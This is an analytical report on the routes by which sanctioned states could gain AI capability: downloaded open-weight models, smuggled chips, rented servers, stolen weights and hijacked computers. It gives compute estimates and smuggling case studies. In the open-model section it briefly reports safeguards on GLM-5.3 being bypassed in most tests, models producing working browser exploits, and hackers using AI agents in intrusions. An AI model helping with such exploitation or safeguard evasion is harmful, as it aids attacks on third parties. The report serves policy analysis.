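# How sanctioned states could obtain AI capability: smuggled chips, rented servers, open models, stolen weights and hacked computers

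## What does a sanctioned state need to have AI capability?

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips. A few mostly American companies design them, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. The United States uses its hold over that supply to decide which countries may buy the chips, and it blocks almost all sales to North Korea, Iran and Russia. Most Western AI companies also refuse customers in those countries.

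A sanctioned government has five ways to get around the restrictions. It can download a published model, smuggle chips, rent servers through an intermediary, steal a company's private model, or hack into other people's computers and run its work on them. Most of the public evidence on smuggling chips, renting servers and hijacking computers concerns China, which has more money and faces looser rules than the other three states. What Chinese buyers have achieved is therefore usually closer to an upper limit for those states than to a forecast.

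Here, a state has AI capability if it can use a strong model for as long as a task takes, without depending on anyone who would refuse to help if asked openly.

### Weights, compute, people and electricity

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without further help from its developer. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the file and let customers use the model only through the developer's own service, which makes it a closed model. An outsider who wants a closed model can copy the file without permission, which is called weight theft, or ask the model a great many questions and train a second model on the answers. The second method, called distillation, produces only an imitation, and the outsider must still pay to train it.

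Compute is processing power for AI. People measure it in GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that most models run on, and in GPU-hours, one GPU working for one hour. Because some chips are more powerful than others, they express totals in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their 8-bit operations per second. AI needs compute for training, which makes a model from data; fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training; and inference, which means running the model to get answers. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at leading AI companies that break down their spending, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

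Electricity supply matters little for a single AI server but is decisive for a very large cluster. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its model database, puts an Nvidia server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts and adds 8% for cooling and other overheads in a modern data centre. An ordinary office building can supply the resulting 11 kilowatts. The same formula gives about 138 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. A load of that size needs its own grid connection, and Epoch AI already tracks large AI data centres using satellite images and building permits.

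A state also needs skilled people, though it is harder to say how many. *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how a newly formed team trained a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch in three months. The team first had to build six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, and its training software went through more than 130 versions. Separate groups handled data, infrastructure, training and evaluation. The worst faults involved more than one group's work, so no single group could have found the cause. AI agents traced five such faults in about a month. This could help a sanctioned state, because a downloaded model can act as such an agent and do the work of some of the engineers the state lacks. Running a finished model takes only one or two competent administrators and users who know what to ask it.

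Each of the five routes supplies only part of what a sanctioned state needs. Smuggling usually works by diversion, in which a trader takes goods sold for a permitted destination and sends them on to a forbidden one. The buyer of record is often a front company, a firm that buys or rents in its own name for a hidden customer. Hijacked compute means computers that an intruder uses for AI work without the owner's consent. A variant, LLMjacking, uses stolen accounts or keys to run AI models at the account holder's expense, so the thief gets a closed model's answers but not its weights.

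| Route | Weights | Compute | Electricity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smuggling chips | No | Yes | No | No |
| Renting through an intermediary | No | Yes | Yes | The provider's technicians only |
| Stealing weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hijacking computers | No, though LLMjacking gives use of a model | Yes, until the owner notices | Yes | No |

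A state can get a model by downloading an open one or stealing weights, and it can get computing power by smuggling chips, renting servers or hijacking computers. Treating all five routes as alternatives to one another is therefore slightly misleading. A state needs one from each group, unless it plans to train its own model, which requires skilled people whom none of the routes supplies.

### Three jobs

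The compute a sanctioned state needs depends on the task, and the requirements differ by a factor of millions. Three tasks serve as reference points.

Job A is to run a strong open-weight model for a hacking or intelligence team for a year, on one server with eight GPUs. Running eight GPUs for all 8,760 hours of the year takes 70,080 GPU-hours.

Jobs B and C involve training, and for training there is a simple rule:

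training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the weights file, and the tokens are the fragments of text, mostly short words or parts of words, on which the model trains. To process one token, the chip does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct its errors takes about four more, for a total of six. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the model for each token, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. The rule works well where it can be checked. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8×10^25 operations. The public dataset *Compute-intensive models* records the same figure from Meta's paper.

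Converting operations into hours also requires an assumption about how fast the chip runs in practice. An H100 can in theory do about 9.9×10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of that peak, because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. The estimates for the three jobs use 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40% of the peak.

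Job B fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, such as documents in one language or on one technical subject. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2×10^19 operations. One chip running at 4×10^14 operations a second would need 105,000 seconds, or about 29 GPU-hours. The server from job A would finish in under four hours.

Job C trains a near-frontier model from scratch, using 5×10^26 operations. The same division gives 1.25×10^12 GPU-seconds, or about 350 million GPU-hours, which would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days. The job would take about 195 days if the chips ran at 30% of peak, and about 117 days at 50%.

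| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Set-up | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run a strong model for a year | Depends on use | 70,080 | One 8-GPU server | About 11 kW |
| B: fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2×10^19 | About 29 | The same server, under four hours | About 11 kW |
| C: train a near-frontier model | 5×10^26 | About 350 million | 100,000 H100s, 145 days | About 138 MW |

Job A still fits on one server in late 2026, but the largest open-weight models need a recent one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, one of the largest, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits (half a byte) each, so the file takes up at least 1.4 terabytes, all of which has to fit in the GPUs' memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has enough memory, and Dell lists one as compatible. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes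 each, have less than half the memory required. For H200s, an intermediate generation, the setup guide in the *Kimi K3* recipe for vLLM, free software for serving models, spreads the model over two servers. A state with older chips must double or triple the hardware or use a smaller model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and would fit comfortably on eight H100s.

Job B is fairly small. To test their new model, SII and Xinxu AI fine-tuned it on 6 billion tokens and called that lightweight. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 1,750 GPU-hours, sixty times as many as job B, or nine days on a single server. Using Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would increase job B only from 29 to 43 GPU-hours, although holding the whole model in memory during training would require many more chips. All of these jobs could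 be done within days on hardware that fits in a cupboard.

Job C is the least certain estimate, and it could be too high or too low. Its 5×10^26 operations match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run that the institute can document. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so today's undisclosed runs are probably larger. Job C also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that developers including OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research compute on experiments and on versions that they never release. By that finding, a developer starting from scratch would need more than twice the compute of job C.

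A state willing to trail the leaders needs much less compute. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model, with 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule, that took about 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of job C, or 7 million GPU-hours. The company places the model three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a smaller training run, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3×10^24 operations, or about 2 million GPU-hours. Such firms normally work with less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

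These smaller figures somewhat understate what an imitator needs, because they leave out failed attempts and the reinforcement learning that follows the main run. For the model that SII and Xinxu AI trained, the rule gives about 150,000 GPU-hours, but *No Second Run* gives "hundreds of thousands" for runs of this kind, and the team had first stopped two pilot runs partway. Still, 7 million GPU-hours is 10,000 H100s running for a month, about a fiftieth of job C, so a route that fails at job C might still work at this scale.

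Training for longer can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. With 10,000 H100s, job C would take four years. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs shouldn't last longer than about nine months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish with a better model. Completing job C in nine months would take more than 50,000 H100s. The standard version uses 100,000, which would cost $3.4 billion at Nvidia's 2022 launch price of $34,000 each, not counting other equipment such as cables and power transformers. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025 and needed 300 megawatts. In the same dataset, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

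### What the law forbids

Iran and North Korea are under near-total American embargoes. With narrow exceptions, such as food and medicine, US companies may not sell them goods, software or services without a licence, and regulators seldom grant one for anything resembling advanced computing. The rules also cover resale, so a trader in a third country who resells an American GPU to Iran breaks US law.

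North Korea is also under UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2397, of December 2017, forbids trade in electronic products and parts with the country, according to Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026). The resolution binds every UN member, including China. This matters because the Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, which made up about 6% of those shipped in 2025, and China has no general reason to enforce US rules on them.

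Export controls and sanctions on Russia tightened sharply after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The controls aim to keep both advanced and everyday chips out of the country (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The United States prohibits most sales or requires a licence that it often denies. Separate sanctions cover many Russian banks, arms makers and technology firms by name. No UN resolution bars Chinese companies from selling chips to Russia.

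China faces milder restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, but lower-end chips still go there routinely. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, and loosened them later that year. The rules leave enough unmet demand for a large black market. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

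The rules differ most on renting. A Chinese company may lease time on chips in a data centre outside China, which Epoch AI describes as "generally permitted" so long as the customer is on no sanctions list and the work breaks no end-use rule. An American cloud provider that knowingly leased the same chips to an Iranian or North Korean customer would violate the embargo, and one that leased them to a sanctioned Russian firm would also break the law. A Chinese firm that rents a thousand GPUs in Malaysia may therefore be doing nothing illegal, and its success is weak evidence of what a North Korean agency could rent under its own name. The agency would have to hide its identity throughout the lease.

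### Four yardsticks

The comparison uses the same four measures for every route. The first is cost per useful GPU-hour, or everything the state spends divided by the hours of computing that advance the job. Leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. An H100 bought at its launch price and run continuously for that long costs about a dollar an hour before electricity. If a smuggler charges double and half the hours are lost to faults that Nvidia will not help repair, the cost rises to about four dollars per useful hour. With hijacked chips, the state doesn't buy the hardware, but it still pays the hackers and loses hours each time an owner shuts them out.

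The largest attainable scale is the number of chips a route can provide for one job at one time. Eight are enough for jobs A and B. Job C needs tens of thousands in constant communication, because each chip must keep exchanging results with the others during training. A thousand hacked servers on separate networks can answer many questions in parallel, but they would be hard to combine into a system that can train a model.

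Different people could notice each route. A smuggler has to get past the manufacturer, the shipping agent and the customs officer. Someone renting servers has to keep satisfying the cloud provider and a bank every month. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice a higher power bill or slower responses. The consequences of discovery also vary. A seized shipment means lost money, while a detected intrusion can expose the hackers' tools and their other targets.

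The last yardstick is how long the supply is likely to last compared with the length of the job. For hijacked machines, this depends on dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a system before someone removes them. If a source of compute has a 5% chance of disappearing in any given week, it will almost certainly survive the four hours of job B. It has about a 35% chance of lasting the 145 days of job C and a 7% chance of lasting the full year of job A. Losing the source doesn't always end the job. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, and an inference job can move to another server within hours if the state has one available. The yardstick therefore covers replacement as well as survival, because a route that fails often but is easy to replace can supply compute for longer than one that fails once and is hard to replace.

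## How far do free, downloadable models get a sanctioned state?

Downloading an open-weight model gives a state a finished AI system for little more than the cost of storing it. The model can run on a computer with no internet connection. A company that sells access to a closed model can read its customers' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot. No laboratory can enforce a guardrail once users have the weights, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

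Such a download is also hard to prevent. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of December 2026, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there lists the commands for starting the model. The weights fit on a few portable disks at most, so someone in a permitted country could download them and pass them on. The download doesn't give the state chips, a place to run them, or any right to the next version.

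### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis, and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the gap was 93 days, or about three months. Other leading open models trailed by roughly two to six months on release.

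Epoch AI's own index gives a similar result. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a separate Epoch AI index of cyber ability. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

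These figures differ partly because they describe different models. Lee and Barry published in October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing it, so the release may not have narrowed the cyber gap much. The most capable open model overall is therefore not necessarily the best for a hacking team.

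The choice of test matters as well. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall but to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, so by its tests the cyber gap was the smaller of the two. Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

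Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so a state that gives a model unfamiliar work should probably expect a lag closer to eight to ten months.

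A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in quality, which can change quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Changes to the index could explain some of that, but the leading companies had also released better models by then.

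All of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that laboratories have not released publicly, so the true gap is larger than any of the published figures. Laboratories sometimes share such a model with only a few outsiders. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, only to selected defenders.

That head start lasted about five months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments also suggest that the model is capable. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had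 GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the frontier can therefore be very useful to a state's hackers.

### What it takes to run one

The memory a model needs follows from a short formula:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

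Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table applies the formula to five open-weight models and shows how many eight-H100 servers, each with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, would hold each model's 4-bit version. The parameter counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Inkling, an American model, come from Willison and from Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*.

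| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100 servers at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 1.1 TB | 0.55 TB | 1 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1.95 TB | 0.98 TB | 0.49 TB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 0.57 TB | 0.28 TB | 0.14 TB | Part of 1 |

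These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A single server with eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold any of the five models at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, because Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further. A state that had built a server for Kimi K3 in the summer could therefore switch to the better model in November without buying more chips.

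Consumer graphics cards are much easier to obtain, but even the largest gaming cards have only about 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 44 of them at 4 bits per parameter. Compressing it to fit on one card would leave about a tenth of a bit per parameter, far too little to preserve what the model has learned. One card can run a smaller model, such as one with 30 billion parameters, which takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and leaves room for long documents. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes and needs two cards.

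In August 2025 Epoch AI found that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, a result listed on its *Open-weight models* page. If that still holds, a state with only gaming hardware is about a year behind rather than three to seven months. It may be worse off, because small models retain fewer facts and tend to lose track of long tasks, which short tests can miss. Compressing a model also makes it less accurate. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy slightly, less if the developer trained the model for it, but errors grow quickly below 4 bits.

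A user can also get by with less hardware by keeping a large model in a server's ordinary memory instead of on GPUs, but the model runs more slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so at 4 bits per parameter the server must read 52 gigabytes per token. Ordinary server memory delivers around 500 gigabytes a second, which limits the model to about ten tokens a second. At that speed, writing a million tokens, which an AI agent can easily do on a long task, would take 28 hours. Eight B300s can read their memory more than a hundred times faster and serve many users at once. The server set-up might suit an analyst who can wait overnight for an answer, but not a team running dozens of agents.

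### Who uses open models in operations

The best-documented recent case comes from a server in Hong Kong that the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026. Its operators had left their files open to anyone on the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes 2,431 files, including stolen source code, attack scripts and logs of AI output, with notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the reasoning and wrote scripts, while Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model work on a computer, ran the commands. Hunt.io considers the activity consistent with a group based in China but doesn't name one.

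Hunt.io's evidence shows that an open-weight model can be useful in an intrusion, but it doesn't establish that the operators ran the model themselves. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, and a group in China has little reason to avoid a Chinese provider. The presence of Claude Code doesn't prove that the operators used an Anthropic model, either. Dubach kept Claude Code but switched the model behind it to Kimi K3, and the Hong Kong operators may have done the same with DeepSeek. A North Korean or Iranian team would gain more from hosting its own copy of a model, because a foreign provider could identify the team and cut it off.

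Clear public cases of Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers running open-weight models on their own machines are hard to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits. Malware that Google links to suspected Russian groups contains decoy code written by a language model, but Google doesn't name the model. Iranian and Russian propagandists use AI to produce political satire and other material. Google also describes attackers trying to get anonymous access to the premium versions of commercial models. The hacking group UNC6508 ran an open-weight model on its victims' machines.

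The lack of cases is weak evidence that these states don't host open models. Google can see what people ask its models, but a model on a private server leaves no records with any AI company. Investigators usually learn of such a model only if its operators make a mistake, as the group in Hong Kong did. Still, attackers wouldn't put so much effort into commercial accounts if free models met all their needs. Either the closed models are good enough to justify the extra risk, or a stolen or free account is easier to get than a server with 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory.

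Russia's use of open models is much clearer in business. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its language models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Some models from Yandex and Sber, two of the country's largest technology developers, are reportedly also based on Chinese models. The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but lack the chips to train them from scratch.

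### Do open weights make the other routes pointless?

For most purposes, open weights remove the need to train a near-frontier model (job C). Running a downloaded model on one server for a year (job A) takes about a five-thousandth of the GPU-hours that training would. Fine-tuning (job B) adds very few more and can adapt the model to Persian documents or Russian military terms. The main remaining reasons to attempt job C are to match unreleased models and to avoid relying on a foreign developer's weights. The Russia Program notes that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Users can't easily check a file of a trillion numbers for other unwanted behaviour.

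Open models also make stealing weights less valuable. A thief who takes the best closed model released to the public gains a lead of perhaps three to seven months over someone who downloads an open one, and still needs chips to run the stolen model. Stealing an unreleased model could give a larger lead.

Smuggling, renting and hijacking still matter because they supply the compute needed to run a downloaded model, and that need grows with use. One server is enough for a small hacking team, but a national surveillance programme needs many. Suppose an intelligence agency wants Kimi K3.1 Pro to read ten million intercepted messages a day, each 1,000 tokens long. At two operations per active parameter per token, that takes about 2×10^21 operations a day. At the chip speed assumed for the three jobs, the agency would need about 60 H100s running continuously to read the messages, and more if the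 model also wrote replies.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and nothing obliges their developers to keep publishing them. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about twelve days before releasing the weights. Chinese developers had gone more than two months without a notable flagship before K3.1 Pro launched, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*).

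If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, switching to an American one would set new users back only about three months. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The setback could be larger for hacking, because Raschka's index doesn't measure cyber ability separately and an American developer might limit that ability before publishing a model, as Moonshot did.

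If American developers stopped as well, the models already in circulation would keep working but slowly fall behind. A state that kept Kimi K3.1 Pro for the whole year of job A would finish with a model about 15 months behind the public frontier. That might hardly matter for translating or sorting documents, which the model would do as well as on the first day. The gap would matter more for hacking, because defenders would be using newer models to find and repair the flaws that the old one could exploit.

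Chinese companies could still sell Russia access to their closed models, since no UN resolution forbids it. But the supplier could cut Russia off, which can't happen with a downloaded model. North Korea would have more trouble buying access openly, and both North Korea and Iran would have stronger reasons than Russia to steal newer weights or distil a closed model.

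## How much computing power can be smuggled, and at what price?

Smugglers have brought several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China, according to the best public estimates. Buyers there have paid around $50,000 for each Nvidia H100, including its share of the server's cost. Comparable estimates for North Korea, Iran and Russia are hard to find, so the Chinese figures have to serve as a guide, though they are more useful for prices and methods than for quantities.

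### From lawful sale to black market

Smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale by a server maker to a company in a country where the chips are legal. That company may be a front, or a real data centre business that orders more than it needs. Brokers then send the servers through a transit country to dealers in China, who can advertise them because reselling restricted chips is legal there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings that gave stock levels offered about 1,200 GPUs on average, though sellers may exaggerate.

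The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert technology worth about $2.5 billion to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. Prosecutors allege that the buyer of record, which they call Company-1, had no room to store or use all the servers it ordered, and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

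The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It gives no other figure for servers reaching China, but Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the case, $510 million is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If the allegation is true, in two months one network delivered more than a quarter of the compute that job C requires.

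Prosecutors have proved only part of this. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom they describe as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have also indicted Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, but not Supermicro. Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but a court has yet to test the $2.5 billion figure. In a smaller case involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China.

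The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, though he conceded that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of unopened boxes, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

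Much smaller shipments also get through. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals, and the chips were frequently a small item in a large order.

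### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Epoch built one model of how chips leave the legal supply chain and another of how dealers sell them in China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two models should give similar totals.

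The diversion model starts from court cases and press investigations:

smuggled total ≈ chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of them. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing GPUs having gone to China. It then divides the reduced total by the share of smuggling that gets detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Its median guess of about 25% draws on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rate may be higher than the share of contraband that police intercept, because a scheme counts as detected even if investigators learn of it years later, and catching one repeat offender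 can reveal many earlier shipments.

The range depends mainly on this guess about what share of the smuggling investigators have detected. The diversion model's median is 530,000 H100-equivalents, which at a detection rate of 24.5% implies that around 130,000 from the known cases really arrived. If investigators have found only 10% of the trade, the same 130,000 implies a total of 1.3 million. A rate of 60% gives about 220,000, and 80% gives about 160,000. Epoch AI puts the upper limit for the rate at 80% in its main text but 60% in a footnote, a discrepancy that affects only the low end of the model's results.

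The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, an almost sixtyfold difference. The model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

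The combined interval is narrower than either model's own, partly because Epoch AI averages simulated results from the two models, so a high result from one often offsets a low result from the other. Errors cancel this way only if they are unrelated, but both models rely on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

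Two other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate for 2024 into 2025. The table gives the three medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
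| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on how powerful the smuggled chips were than on how many there were. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, which includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, the generation after the H200, because the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both describe a large trade in them.

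The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method, so a mistake in the CNAS estimate could affect all three. Even if every smuggled shipment had been detected and Megaspeed had smuggled nothing, the $510 million of hardware in the Supermicro indictment would mean that tens of thousands of H100-equivalents had reached China.

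### What a smuggled GPU-hour costs

Epoch AI gives both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two orders. Chips that the manufacturer priced at $50 million resold for $103 million, a premium of 106%, and chips priced at $180 million resold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. The first order resold for slightly more than that, and the second for less.

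A chip's cost per hour is its price divided by the roughly 34,000 hours it runs over a working life of 3.9 years. The table also includes a third order, for which only the resale price is known.

| Order | H100s | Manufacturer's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $103 million | About 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | $1.51 |
| $230 million | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | $1.40 |
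| $120 million | 2,400 | Unknown | $50,000 | $1.46 |

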